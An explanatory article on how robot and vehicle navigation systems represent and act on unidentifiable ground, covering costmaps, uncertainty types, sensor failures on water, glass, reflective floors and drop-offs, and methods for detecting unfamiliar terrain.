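# How robots and vehicles should act on ground they cannot identify

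## What does it mean for a machine not to know the ground ahead?

Mobile robots, such as delivery carts, four-legged inspection robots, planetary rovers and driverless taxis, choose their own path. Several times a second, they must decide whether they can cross the next few metres of ground. This is usually easy, but it becomes hard when the sensors miss something on the ground or the software has never encountered that kind of ground. Both problems affect commercial fleets as well as research vehicles. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that Waymo suspended its service during a November storm after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

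### From sensor readings to a path

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes how most practical ground robots, wheeled or legged, navigate. The robot uses its sensors to build a map of its surroundings, works out which parts it can cross, and plans a path through them.

Three sensors supply most of the map's data. A camera records colour and texture but gives no direct distance. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A depth camera produces an image in which every pixel holds a distance. To place a pixel on the map, the software finds the point in space that lies at the measured distance along the line from the lens through that pixel. It uses the robot's position and heading to locate that point in the map, then rounds the horizontal coordinates to a grid cell. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) describes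 this process for a robot whose map cells all start with a 0.5 probability of being occupied. The software marks a cell "free" or "occupied" only once its probability has crossed a threshold.

Each sensor covers gaps in the others. In *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026), a flat lidar scan of a scene with pedestrians filled 896 cells, all from structure at leg height. Adding depth that a neural network estimated from the camera image raised the count to 1,919, because torsos and shoulders also appeared.

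The resulting grid is a costmap, in which each cell holds the estimated cost of driving or stepping there. Nav2's *Environmental Representation*, part of the manual for an open-source navigation package, lists what a cell may contain: unknown, free, occupied, or a raised cost near an obstacle. The Nav2 code stores these as numbers, with 0 for free space, 254 for an obstacle and 255 for no information. ROS Wiki's *costmap_2d*, the documentation of a similar, older package, describes how sensor readings change the cells. A reading can mark the cell where the beam hit something and clear the cells between the sensor and that point. The software then spreads cost outwards from each obstacle, decreasing with distance, so that paths keep a margin around it.

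The value 255 matters most for unknown ground, but the ROS Wiki page leaves its interpretation to whoever uses the map. Nav2's *Costmap 2D* lists a default setting that treats unknown space as free, so a robot with that setting can plan a path through ground it has never observed as readily as across a clear floor.

Labelling ground "free" or "occupied" is often enough indoors, but rough ground needs grades in between. *ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) computes three quantities around each cell: slope, roughness (how far the surface deviates from a flat plane) and step height. It divides each by the robot's limit for that quantity and takes a weighted average, *g*. The cost is then 2*g*³/(1 + *g*³), which is about 0.22 for ground at half the robot's limits, 1 at the limits and about 1.78 at twice the limits. This curve keeps the cost of small bumps low and stops one extreme reading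 from outweighing the rest.

Other systems learn the cost instead. Triest and colleagues recorded roughly four hours of expert driving and trained a network to assign costs that make the expert's route the lowest-cost one. A robot can also correct a cost after crossing the ground. In *Terrain-Aware Autonomous Planetary Exploration for Exteroceptive-Proprioceptive Mapping with Quadruped Scouts* (2026), the robot bases a cell's value on the cell's shape until it has walked there, then raises or lowers the value using proprioception, its sense of its own body.

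Planning is the last step. One common method simulates several hundred short candidate drives, adds up the penalties of the cells under each, adds a penalty for the distance still to go, and steers towards those with the lowest totals. The planner's only information about the ground is the numbers in the cells, so the robot's doubt about a patch affects the path only if those numbers reflect it.

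### The same ground, different machines

Traversability is how safely and easily a given machine can cross a given patch of ground. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Tele-Traversability* that it depends on the robot as well as the terrain. Wheeled and tracked machines need continuous contact with the ground, clearance under the chassis and room to steer, and they can slip and lose control even where the shape of the ground is suitable. Legged machines need a series of usable footholds and must stay balanced as their weight moves from one to the next. *CrossTracer* (2026) gives stairs, grass and kerbs as examples of features that a legged and a wheeled robot may rate differently in the same scene. A car has the constraints of any wheeled machine, but its speed means that it needs a long distance to brake, so it must judge the ground from further away, where its sensor readings are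 sparser.

*Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) builds this split into the software. All robots share one map of terrain types, but each robot has its own score for each type. Ignoring what a particular robot can do also produces false stops, in which the robot halts or detours in front of safe ground. In the simulations of *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026), a costmap that treated rough ground as impassable tended to block areas that the legged robot could cross.

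### Four kinds of ignorance

"The robot did not know the ground" can describe four quite different situations, and they leave different traces in the costmap.

A machine's sensors often get no readings from beyond the edge of a drop-off, such as a stair, ditch or cliff, and mapping software tends to fill the gap with its best estimate. Zuo and colleagues show why that estimate is dangerous. If the unseen patch is equally likely to rise or fall at 20 degrees, the average of the two surfaces is flat, so a slope computed from the average is zero, although the true slope is 20 degrees either way. They instead sample many plausible surfaces, score how difficult each would be to cross, and add a penalty where the scores differ.

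One experiment tested this on a simulated cliff with partly unobserved edges, with ten trials on each of two routes. When the planner scored paths using the average surface, the robot reached the goal in 2 of 20 trials and fell in the other 18. When the planner sampled many possible surfaces and applied the full penalty for uncertainty, the robot reached the goal in 18 trials. Sampling without the penalty gave 8 successes, all on the easier route, so the penalty kept the robot off the edge on the harder one. The experiment covered only one simulated robot and two routes, but the planner was the same in all three conditions, which makes the cause fairly clear.

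Hidden hazards include vegetation as well as holes. One of the networks that Triest and colleagues tried on a full-size off-road vehicle gave a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view. The vehicle planned a path into it and got stuck in a dead end. Networks with extra training in predicting unseen parts of the map gave the same area a high cost, and the vehicle took the longer trail.

Other ground is in plain view but unlike anything in the model's training data (out-of-distribution). The same vehicle met cones on its trail, which were absent from its training data. When the planner used the network's average cost estimate, which was too low, it planned a path straight through them. When it gave more weight to the highest costs in the predicted range, the vehicle steered round the cones into the grass. It also drove more slowly over the whole course, at 4.49 metres per second against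 4.79. The trial covered only one 1.4-kilometre course and a handful of incidents, so it shows how the method works but is weaker evidence of how much it helps.

*Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (Bricarello, Soares and colleagues, 2026) describes unfamiliar ground and impassable ground as related but distinct. A robot may be safe on brightly painted pavement it has never encountered, yet fall on a sheet of ice like those it has encountered many times.

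A machine can also misread ground with confidence, so that its map holds a definite but wrong value. Glare from a shiny surface can put holes and spikes into a depth image, and *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* describes how these turn, frame after frame, into occupied cells where nothing stands. If each bad frame is 70% evidence for an obstacle and the map treats frames as independent, three frames raise the cell's probability of being occupied to about 93%, even though the same reflection caused all three. Repeated frames can also strengthen the opposite error, in which a hazard is recorded as clear floor. Of the four kinds, this seems to me the worst to meet without a second sensor, because the cell contains no sign of the error.

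Finally, a machine may recognise the ground but lack one fact about it. A car can identify water across the road without knowing how deep it is. Bricarello and colleagues point out that ground of identical shape can differ in friction, softness and how much weight it bears. In one outdoor trial, Zuo and colleagues started their robot too close to a mound of loose soil, and it chose to drive up the gentler side. The map showed the mound's shape correctly, but a supervisor stopped the run because loose soil offers little grip, which a purely geometric method cannot detect.

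Real hazards combine these kinds of uncertainty. In a flooded underpass, the water may be recognisable but its depth unknown, and it hides the road surface, where a manhole cover may be missing.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers divide uncertainty by whether more knowledge would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcome that remains even on well-known ground, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each from off-road driving, using traction, the ratio between the speed a robot commands and the speed it achieves. The aleatoric example is two patches of vegetation that look the same to every sensor on board but give different traction. More training data would not remove that variation. The epistemic example is terrain that the training data did not represent, where more data or a better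 look could reduce the uncertainty.

Whether a robot can resolve its uncertainty about the ground depends on what it can do. A camera cannot measure the traction of a particular patch, but a robot that can put a foot on it may find out in a second. Similarly, a measurement would settle the depth of a particular puddle, even though puddles in general vary.

It makes sense for a planner to treat aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differently. Cai and colleagues handle aleatoric uncertainty by simulating each drive with a pessimistic traction value, which lets the robot accept some slip where the time saved is worth it. For epistemic uncertainty, they add a cost that steers the robot away from unfamiliar terrain, where the traction prediction itself is unreliable. Both measures can fail when the model confidently misreads the ground, because it predicts a narrow range of traction and does not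 flag the terrain as unfamiliar.

### What the machine can do, and when it should cross

A robot has few possible responses to ground it cannot identify. It can go round, which takes more time or energy. It can treat the patch as impassable until evidence shows otherwise, as the robot in *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) does with all unknown space. It can slow down, which shortens its braking distance and gives it time to take more readings; the same robot has a reduced speed of 0.15 metres per second, compared with its usual 0.50. It can look closer from another angle, or touch the ground with a foot or an arm before putting its weight there. It can also stop, or ask a person, who may be far away and viewing the scene through the robot's cameras.

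In the simplest case, the robot must choose between crossing the ground and going around it. Let *p* be the probability that the crossing fails, *L* the loss if it fails, and *D* the loss from taking the detour, with both losses measured in the same units and relative to a successful crossing. The average loss from crossing is *p* × *L*, so the robot should cross only when *p* × *L* is less than *D*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *D*/*L*.

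If a detour adds 3 minutes, a robot should cross a patch of ground only when the expected time lost to failure is less than that. If failure would send the robot over a cliff and destroy it, and the robot is worth 10,000 minutes of its working time, the probability of failure, *p*, must be below 0.0003. If failure means that someone spends 10 minutes pulling the robot out of mud, *p* can be as high as 0.3. A patch with a 1% chance of failure is therefore worth crossing in the second case but far too dangerous in the first, where the expected loss is 100 minutes, even though the ground may look the same in both.

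The rule still works when the robot is uncertain, provided it can reliably estimate the probabilities. If a robot is 99% sure that a dark patch is harmless shadow and 1% sure that it is a shaft that would destroy it, then *p* is 0.01 and the robot should go round. It should cross only if it is more than 99.97% sure that the patch is shadow.

The decision then depends on a trustworthy estimate of *p*, and the evidence needed grows as the stakes rise. On familiar ground, one can estimate *p* by counting failures in past crossings. If each crossing is an independent trial, nine in a row without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below 0.3. Concluding that it is below 0.0003 takes about 10,000 such crossings. On unfamiliar ground there are no past crossings to count, but a learned model will still output a figure that looks just like those it gives for familiar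 ground. Training data are likely to be scarcest where *L* is largest because, as Cai and colleagues note, it is often undesirable to gather data on collisions or on falls at a cliff edge.

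## Why do water, glass, drop-offs and shiny floors mislead sensors?

Lidar and most depth cameras measure distance with light, on the assumption that the light came straight back from the first solid surface in its path. Asphalt, carpet and soil usually fit this assumption because they are opaque and matt. They scatter light in all directions, so some of it returns to the sensor from almost any angle. Water, glass and polished floors let light through or reflect it in one direction, and beyond the edge of a drop-off there may be no surface in view. An ordinary camera receives plenty of light in all four cases, but software has to work out whether the picture shows the ground, something behind it or a reflection.

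### Water

Water looks different depending on the viewing angle. Seen from straight above, it reflects about 2% of the light, so a camera mostly records the bottom. A camera 1.5 metres above the road sees a puddle 20 metres away at an angle of about 4 degrees to the surface. At that angle the puddle reflects about 63% of the light, according to Fresnel's equations, the standard formulas for reflection at a smooth surface. The distant puddle therefore shows mostly sky or trees, and it may look like dark asphalt by the time the car is next to it.

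*The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026), a paper on locating boats by lidar, explains that water absorbs most of the sensor's near-infrared pulses or reflects them away, so the sensor records nothing. Bubbles in a wave or wake scatter some light back as stray points. Very calm water can mirror the structures above it, and the lidar then records those structures instead of the water. The physics is the same on a flooded road.

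None of this gives the water's depth. Even where a camera can see the bottom, the water looks shallower than it is because light bends as it leaves the surface. Water 40 centimetres deep looks about 30 centimetres deep from directly above, and shallower still when viewed at an angle.

In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) mention several reported incidents in which automated vehicles failed to handle flood water safely. They knew of no public driving dataset that focused on water hazards and had a full set of sensors, so they made one by driving a car with cameras and a lidar as close to the water as was safe at five sites around Brisbane. The lidar often returned no points across most of the water.

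They also tested how well neural networks could outline the water in the camera images. They scored each network by dividing the area where its prediction and the real water overlap by the total area that either covers, so 100% is a perfect match. One network, which they trained at a site with puddles, scored 87% at that site and between 7% and 31% at the other four. The 87% comes from the recording used for training, so the lower figures are a better guide to performance in a new flood. The other networks, built for off-road terrain, city floods or general water detection, scored no higher than 44% at any site.

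The most important errors for driving are detecting water too late and detecting water that isn't there. At one site, the puddle-trained network missed most of the flooding at a moderate distance and detected it only close up, when a car would have less room to brake. Several networks also detected water where there was none, often because of shadows or uneven road surfaces, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

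Polarisation can help a camera detect water without relying on colour. Light reflected from water vibrates more in one direction than in others, and a camera with polarising filters can measure the difference. By Fresnel's equations, if the camera is 1.5 metres above the water, the reflected light is fully polarised about 2 metres ahead. This falls to about 54% at 5 metres and 13% at 20 metres, so the cue is weak at the distances where a moving car needs it most. These figures do not account for light from the bottom of the water or polarisation in the sky.

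A map of the dry road could help measure the water's depth. Still water is level, so the height of the waterline minus the mapped height of the road gives the depth at each point. Malone and colleagues recorded four of their sites again without water, partly to support map-based methods of detection. These methods depend on knowing the car's position, which flooding also makes harder to determine. Eight programs that recognise places from camera images made no mistakes on the dry roads, but their accuracy fell by 5 to 18 percentage points on average when the roads were flooded. The map would also be wrong wherever the flood had washed the road away.

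Combining sensors can keep a robot on course through shallow water. In *The Composite Visual-Laser Navigation Method Applied in Indoor Poultry Farming Environments* (2025), a farm robot estimated its heading from both lidar and a camera, then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one that seemed more reliable. On a waterlogged aisle, the lidar measurements drifted. At the worst point, the lidar estimate had a weight of 0.16 and the camera estimate 0.84. The robot strayed at most 7 centimetres from its path, compared with 33 centimetres using lidar alone. This method corrects the steering but does not measure the water's depth.

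### Glass

A lidar pulse that hits a window may pass through, reflect off the glass as it would off a mirror, or return a weak signal from the pane itself. Each outcome shows up differently on the map.

If the lidar pulse passes through the glass, the sensor records whatever is behind it. The costmap software then clears every cell up to that point, including the window's own cell. Repeated scans therefore raise the estimated probability that the way is open.

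A lidar pulse that bounces off glass may hit a real object and return by the same route. The lidar measures the whole length of the path but places the object straight ahead, beyond the glass. If a robot is 2 metres from a pane and a wall is 3 metres behind the robot, the pulse travels 2 metres to the pane and then 5 metres back past the robot to the wall. A false wall therefore appears 7 metres ahead of the robot, 5 metres beyond the pane.

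These false points, called ghosts, are mirror images of real objects. Once software has located the pane, it can move these points back to their true positions. In an example from *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* (2024), a robot at the door of a room used a reflection to map a wall outside its field of view.

Older methods of removing ghosts compare each one with the real object that caused it. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) notes that both must then appear in the same scan, which is likely for a stationary lidar with an all-round view but unlikely for one on a moving robot. The paper instead uses the strength of the returning light over time, rather than a single distance. Its network, trained mainly on ghosts from glass, also found ghosts from water and metal, but the paper shows only example scenes for those surfaces and gives no error rates.

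Depth cameras have similar trouble. In *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that they often produce no reading on glass or record the background behind it. Their method uses a neural network to estimate the shape of the scene from a colour image. The network estimates shape well but not scale, so the software stretches and shifts the estimate to match the depth camera's readings. It tries many matches, each based on a small patch of the image, and keeps the one that fits the whole image best. This usually rules out matches based on bad readings from glass, because more of the patches show wall and floor.

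On 316 images with severe errors, this method had an average depth error of 17%, compared with 32% when fitting all the readings at once. At 3 metres, a 17% error is still about half a metre. The method also depends on glass filling less than half of the image, which may not be the case when a robot faces a glass wall.

Other sensors avoid some of the optical problem. Ordinary window glass appears opaque in a thermal image because it blocks long-wave infrared, but it can be hard to distinguish from a wall at the same temperature. Ultrasound bounces off glass, though a simple sensor gives only one distance for a wide area. Zheng and colleagues add that extra sensors make a robot more expensive and complex, and are often too slow or give too few measurements for navigation.

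*Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) combines ultrasound with a depth camera on a 280-gram drone. The camera measures distance by timing the return of infrared light it emits. Most of that light bounces away from a pane and leaves a hole in the depth image, but the ray that meets the glass at a right angle comes straight back and makes a small bright spot. The spot gives the distance to the glass, and its position in the image gives the angle of the pane. The software uses the ultrasonic reading to discard objects further away, finds a round spot surrounded by empty pixels, and fills the hole with a surface at the right depth.

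The researchers carried the drone towards a pane by hand. When they approached clear glass head-on, the system detected it in 96% of cases, and 92% of its detections were correct. With objects behind the glass, the detection rate fell to 80%, and when the approach was also angled by 5 degrees, it fell to 41%, with or without ultrasound. The camera's horizontal view extends 28 degrees to either side, so if the pane is turned further than that, no ray within view meets it at a right angle and there is no spot to find. Hopkins and colleagues describe an earlier system that pairs lidar, for glass seen nearly head-on, with a polarisation camera for steeper angles. Another drone gently touches a suspected pane to check it.

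Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GlassGuard*, took a different approach and used the structure around the glass. Their system works in four steps:

1. A slimmed-down version of SAM3, a large network that outlines objects in images, finds the glass in the camera image.
2. The software searches the nearby lidar points for straight lines, which often come from the window frame. Two upright lines or one horizontal line give the direction of a possible pane.
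3. It checks that direction against the image. The top edge of the pane in the image limits where the real edge can lie, and the real edge should also be horizontal. Together these facts give its direction without any measurement of distance. The software rejects a pane if the two directions differ too much, with a limit of 30 degrees for short panes and about 11 degrees for a pane 4 metres long.
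4. As the robot moves, the software merges repeated sightings of a pane. It removes a pane that crosses floor the lidar has since found to be walkable, or one that no longer lines up with the glass in new images.

The third step matters because a long pane at the wrong angle can block a large area of open floor. In tests at four sites, omitting this step increased the number of false obstacles on the map at any one time by 75%, but hardly changed the share of glass detected.

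Guo and colleagues tested GlassGuard on recordings of 2.1 kilometres of driving across nine scenes. They divided the space into cubes 1 metre wide, then counted how many of the cubes containing glass the system found at least once and how many cubes it wrongly marked as filled. GlassGuard found 85% of the glass with a panoramic camera and 82% with a normal one. The method of Zheng and colleagues found 44%, and MonoGlass3D, a network that predicts panes from a single colour image, found 61%. GlassGuard with a normal camera had about 17 false cubes on its map at a time, compared with 85 for the method of Zheng and colleagues and 290 for MonoGlass3D.

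The ranking also depends on the measure. The panoramic GlassGuard map contained an average of 89% of the glass within 2 metres of the robot, and MonoGlass3D contained 98%. But MonoGlass3D also mapped so many false obstacles that some planned paths became much shorter or disappeared. Both scores count glass as mapped even if it is one cube out of place. GlassGuard's figure for nearby glass fell to 81% with half-metre cubes.

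The remaining gaps could let a robot plan a path into a window. GlassGuard also assumes that panes are flat and nearly upright, and it takes about 0.7 seconds to process each image. The researchers showed planned paths that avoided the glass but did not measure how often a robot would collide with it.

### Polished floors

A polished floor creates ghosts as a window does, but they appear below the ground. If the ceiling is 3 metres high, its reflection appears 3 metres below the floor, and a sensor that picks it up may record a deep hole. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) describes a legged robot whose map showed a trench in place of a reflective metal floor.

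Many depth cameras project a pattern of infrared dots and compare its position in two images. Glare redirects or distorts the pattern, which leaves holes where the camera finds no match and spikes where it matches the wrong dots. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* found that, without glare, about 1% of the readings were holes and 0.5% were spikes. Under severe glare, 45% were holes and 28% were spikes, and the typical depth error rose from 2 to 84 centimetres.

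The researcher proposes a small neural network that scores each reading's reliability from 0 to 1. To train it, the researcher compared depth images taken from several positions. Reflections drift as the robot moves while real objects stay in place, so the comparison shows which readings are reliable. The costmap then leaves out readings that score below 0.3 and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. Under severe glare, this reduced holes to 5% and spikes to 3% of the readings that reached the map. But the training and test recordings came from the same three indoor environments, so the network could perform worse in a new building.

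The costmap rule may also hide real obstacles. It calculates a cell's new probability of being occupied as

*p*(new) = 0.85 × *p*(old) + 0.15 × *R* × *e*,

where *R* is the reliability score and *e* is the evidence for an obstacle. If the evidence is always 1, repeated readings move the probability towards *R*. The software marks a cell as occupied only above 0.7, so an obstacle whose readings all score 0.6 would never appear. One whose readings all score 0.4 would drift below 0.5, the threshold for free space. The study's two main measures of map quality count false obstacles and correctly identified free space, and neither is a direct test for missed obstacles.

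Reflections also mislead ordinary cameras. Xue, Chang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* that image-based detectors could mistake the reflection of a plant or gate for an obstacle while missing real objects on the floor. Small objects such as charging cables are a particular problem because they lie below the beam of a flat-scanning lidar.

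A robot can use its own movement to distinguish reflections in a shiny floor from real obstacles. As it drives forward, a point on the floor should shift in the image by an amount the software can calculate from the wheels' motion and the camera's height and angle. A point above the floor is closer to the camera and shifts more, while a reflection appears to be below the floor and shifts less. Combined with colour and shape cues, this method reduced false detections in a test set of 15 scenes.

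The calculation assumes a flat floor and cannot, by itself, distinguish a reflection from a real hole, because both appear below the floor. A robot that uses this test to dismiss reflections still needs another way to detect the top of a staircase.

### Drop-offs

Drop-offs are hard to detect even with a perfect sensor, because the near edge hides most of the hole. Morton and Olson note in *Positive and Negative Obstacle Detection using the HLD Classifier* that robots often cannot sense a cliff or staircase directly and have to infer it.

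Suppose a sensor is at height *H* above level ground, and a gap of width *w* begins at distance *R*. The lowest line of sight that clears the near edge has slope *H*/*R*, so it falls by *Hw*/*R* as it crosses the gap. The sensor can therefore see the far wall only to that depth. The visible strip fills an angle of about *Hw*/(*R*(*R* + *w*)) radians, while a box of height *h* at distance *R* fills about *h*/*R*.

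The table compares a gap 1 metre wide with a box 1 metre high, for a sensor at a height of 1.5 metres.

| Distance to edge or box | Visible depth of far wall | Angle filled by far wall | Angle filled by box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 3.8 cm | 0.05° | 1.4° |
| 20 m | 7.5 cm | 0.2° | 2.9° |
| 10 m | 15 cm | 0.8° | 5.7° |
| 5 m | 30 cm | 2.7° | 11° |

At long range, doubling the distance halves the angle the box fills in the sensor's view but cuts the angle the gap fills to about a quarter. Higher speed makes the gap harder to detect in time because braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed. A vehicle that doubles its speed must detect the gap from about four times as far away, where the visible strip fills about one-sixteenth of the angle it filled at the original distance.

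Such small angles easily fall between a lidar's beams. The lidar on Malone and colleagues' car has beams 0.7 degrees apart. Mounted at a height of 1.5 metres, a lidar with this spacing would have about a 29% chance of hitting the far wall from 20 metres away, whereas about four beams would hit the box. A beam would be certain to hit the far wall only within about 10 metres. Even then, a single point just below the edge would look the same for a shallow rut as for a deep shaft.

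Downward slopes cause a related problem. A sensor can see the surface of a slope beyond an edge only if the slope is shallower than arctan(*H*/*R*), where *H* is the sensor's height and *R* is its distance from the edge. For a sensor 1.5 metres high and 20 metres away, that limit is about 4.3 degrees. A ramp that falls by 1 metre in every 12 is slightly steeper, so its surface is hidden from there, as a cliff face would be. The ramp comes into view at 18 metres, but a staircase with a slope of 35 degrees comes into view only at about 2 metres.

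Low robots have to get closer still. With a sensor at half a metre, the ramp appears at 6 metres and the stairs at 70 centimetres. The sensors on the legged robots in *ArtPlanner* (2023) are at about this height. When the software filled the hidden area with the highest surface the sensor readings allowed, a cliff looked like a gentle slope until the robot was very close.

A lidar that scans only a horizontal plane cannot detect a staircase going down, because its beam passes over the top. *Real-Time Freespace Segmentation on Autonomous Robots for Detection of Obstacles and Drop-Offs* (Singhani, 2019) used a camera instead. A neural network labelled the safe floor in each image, and the software added the boundary of that area to the costmap as an obstacle. This method can detect the top of a staircase even when the steps are out of view, but the network must recognise the edge from its appearance,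 and motion blur made the results less accurate.

Another option is to map the route in advance. Mozzarelli, Specchia and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments*, found that few of the earlier mapping methods they reviewed could detect drop-offs. Their two-wheeled delivery robot has a lidar with only 16 beams, spaced 2 degrees apart. A person drives the robot around the area, and the software combines scans from many positions into a map that includes kerbs and potholes. The robot can then use the map to plan later trips, but a trench dug after the mapping would not be on it.

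Thermal cameras can help detect ditches at night. Open ground loses heat to the cold sky, but the walls of a ditch partly face each other, so they cool more slowly. They show up as a warm strip, often from further away than the ditch's shape can be detected. Rain reduces the contrast, sunlight can reverse it during the day, and warm wheel tracks can cause false alarms.

### False drops

Robot vacuum cleaners can mistake dark floors for drop-offs. Infrared sensors underneath them shine light downwards and detect its reflection. At the top of a staircase, the floor below is too far away to reflect much light back, so the robot backs away. A black carpet can absorb the light, which makes the robot back away too.

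In *Why Is RoboVac Not Suitable for Black Flooring or Carpet?*, a support page from November 2025, eufy says the problem affects all robot vacuums on the market with infrared drop sensors. It advises owners to block off dark areas with boundary strips or virtual barriers. Ecovacs says in *Will my DEEBOT work on dark or black surface?* that owners cannot adjust the behaviour, and Roborock says in *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?* that owners cannot switch off the sensors because most homes need them.

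A robot vacuum can reasonably avoid any floor that gives a weak reflection. The reflection could come from a black carpet or a staircase, and a dirty patch of carpet is much less serious than a fall. The owner can also see that it is carpet and clean it by hand.

A false drop can be more harmful if the robot changes how it moves in response. In an experiment in *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026), a tracked robot with movable flippers approached a log hidden in tall grass. The lidar could not penetrate the grass, so the map showed the top of the grass as the ground and the gap above the log as a drop. One control program lowered the front flippers to climb down, but they slid under the log and the robot got stuck. A second program, which did not use the map, kept the flippers in their normal position and drove over the log.

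## How can a robot tell that ground is unfamiliar?

A robot with working sensors and clear images can still fail to recognise the ground. An ordinary terrain classifier gives no warning when this happens, because it can only output terrain types from its training data.

### Why classifiers are confident on new ground

A classifier computes a score for each terrain type and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, so none is left for ground of any other type. The percentages depend only on the gaps between the scores. If the types are grass and asphalt, a 2-point gap gives the higher-scoring type 88%, and a 6-point gap gives it 99.8%.

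A terrain classifier's scores depend on whatever features separated the known types during training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane if the airplane has a feature that separates the two animals. A terrain classifier could make the same mistake with a pond covered in green algae. If colour alone was enough to separate grass from asphalt, the network did not need to learn anything else about grass, so it could give the pond a high grass score.

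Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result about a very common kind of network. A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores change linearly. If every number in an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually stays inside one region, where the gap between the top scores keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 100%. The proof shows that confidence need not fall as inputs get further from the training data, though it doesn't directly cover camera images, because pixel values have an upper limit. By contrast, networks that score an input by its distance from stored examples give every type about the same percentage when the input is far from all of those examples.

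Low confidence is also a poor sign of unfamiliarity. A classifier may split its percentages between grass and gravel on a patch that is half of each, even though the robot has crossed hundreds like it. Li and colleagues found the same problem with photographs that contained several objects. They also tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images but also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. The rate for terrain could be quite different, but terrain classifiers have the same underlying problem.

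### Learning from safe ground only

Another approach is to model the familiar ground itself and flag whatever does not fit. For legged robots, this goes back to Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020), in *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*. They steered ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by remote control for about 2.5 hours through a park, a forest and farmland. They then turned its footsteps into training data:

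1. The robot recorded colour and depth images, along with the position of each foothold relative to its body.
2. Software worked out where the camera was for each image, which put all the images and footholds in one coordinate system.
3. The software marked each foothold in the images that showed that spot, including images from before the robot reached it.
4. It cut out a patch of 32 by 32 pixels around the marks, which gave 10,000 examples of safe ground.

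Nobody had to label these images by hand, but all of them are labelled "safe". To collect unsafe examples, the researchers would have had to make the robot fall or sink, and no collection of failures could cover every hazard. The detector can therefore only measure how much a new patch differs from the safe ones. To test it, the researchers took the robot to a search-and-rescue training site and labelled about 500 unsafe patches by hand from each run.

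### Reconstruction error

A robot can check for unfamiliar ground with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image patch into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the patch from that list. The list is too short to preserve every possible image, so the network learns to preserve the patterns in its training patches. It reconstructs familiar gravel almost exactly but should distort a new surface. The robot averages the squared differences between the original and reconstructed patches, and flags the patch as unfamiliar if the average exceeds a threshold.

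The score also depends on how hard a patch is to redraw, so a plain wall the robot has never seen may score lower than familiar but detailed grass. This may explain why Wellhausen and colleagues' autoencoder did poorly when it used only colour. In random pairs of one safe and one unsafe patch, the unsafe patch got the higher score only 39% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Watch Your STEPP* (Ægidius, Hadjivelichkov and colleagues, 2025) uses DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision network, to describe each part of the image with 384 numbers. A smaller network compresses these to 32, then estimates the original 384 from them instead of redrawing pixels. The examples of safe ground come from recordings of people walking and from simulated walks.

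The system's accuracy depended heavily on its training data. On 500 hand-labelled forest images, it was 80% accurate after training on other forest images but only 44% after training on images of an indoor laboratory. Training on all the real and simulated data together raised accuracy to 84%. The researchers chose each threshold to give the best accuracy, so the system would probably be less accurate in a new forest.

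In three outdoor trials, an ANYmal robot using this system walked through grass and avoided trees. A method that used only terrain height failed in one of the same settings. Ægidius and colleagues also report that their system often misjudges terrain missing from its training data. This is a serious weakness in a novelty detector, which is meant to detect such terrain.

### Disagreement between networks

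Another method trains several networks independently on the same data. They tend to agree where the data settle the answer, but may give different answers elsewhere. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation*, use such a group, called an ensemble, on a four-wheeled robot. Each network takes the robot's speed and the terrain under its wheels, and predicts the traction as a bell curve with mean *μᵢ* and variance *σᵢ*². The system then computes:

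- aleatoric variance = the average of *σᵢ*²
- epistemic variance = the average of (*μᵢ* − *μ*)², where *μ* is the average of all the means.

Suppose four networks predict traction values of 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62 for a patch, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The aleatoric variance is 0.04 and the epistemic variance is 0.0002, which suggests familiar ground with variable grip. For a second patch, they predict 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The aleatoric variance is 0.01 and the epistemic variance is 0.05, which suggests unfamiliar ground. The average prediction is 0.6 for both patches, so a planner that used only the average would treat them the same.

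The robot has to run every network in the ensemble. This takes little computing power in Lee and colleagues' system, whose networks have only four small hidden layers. But Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) note in *InFeR* that ensembles often need too much computing power for real-time navigation.

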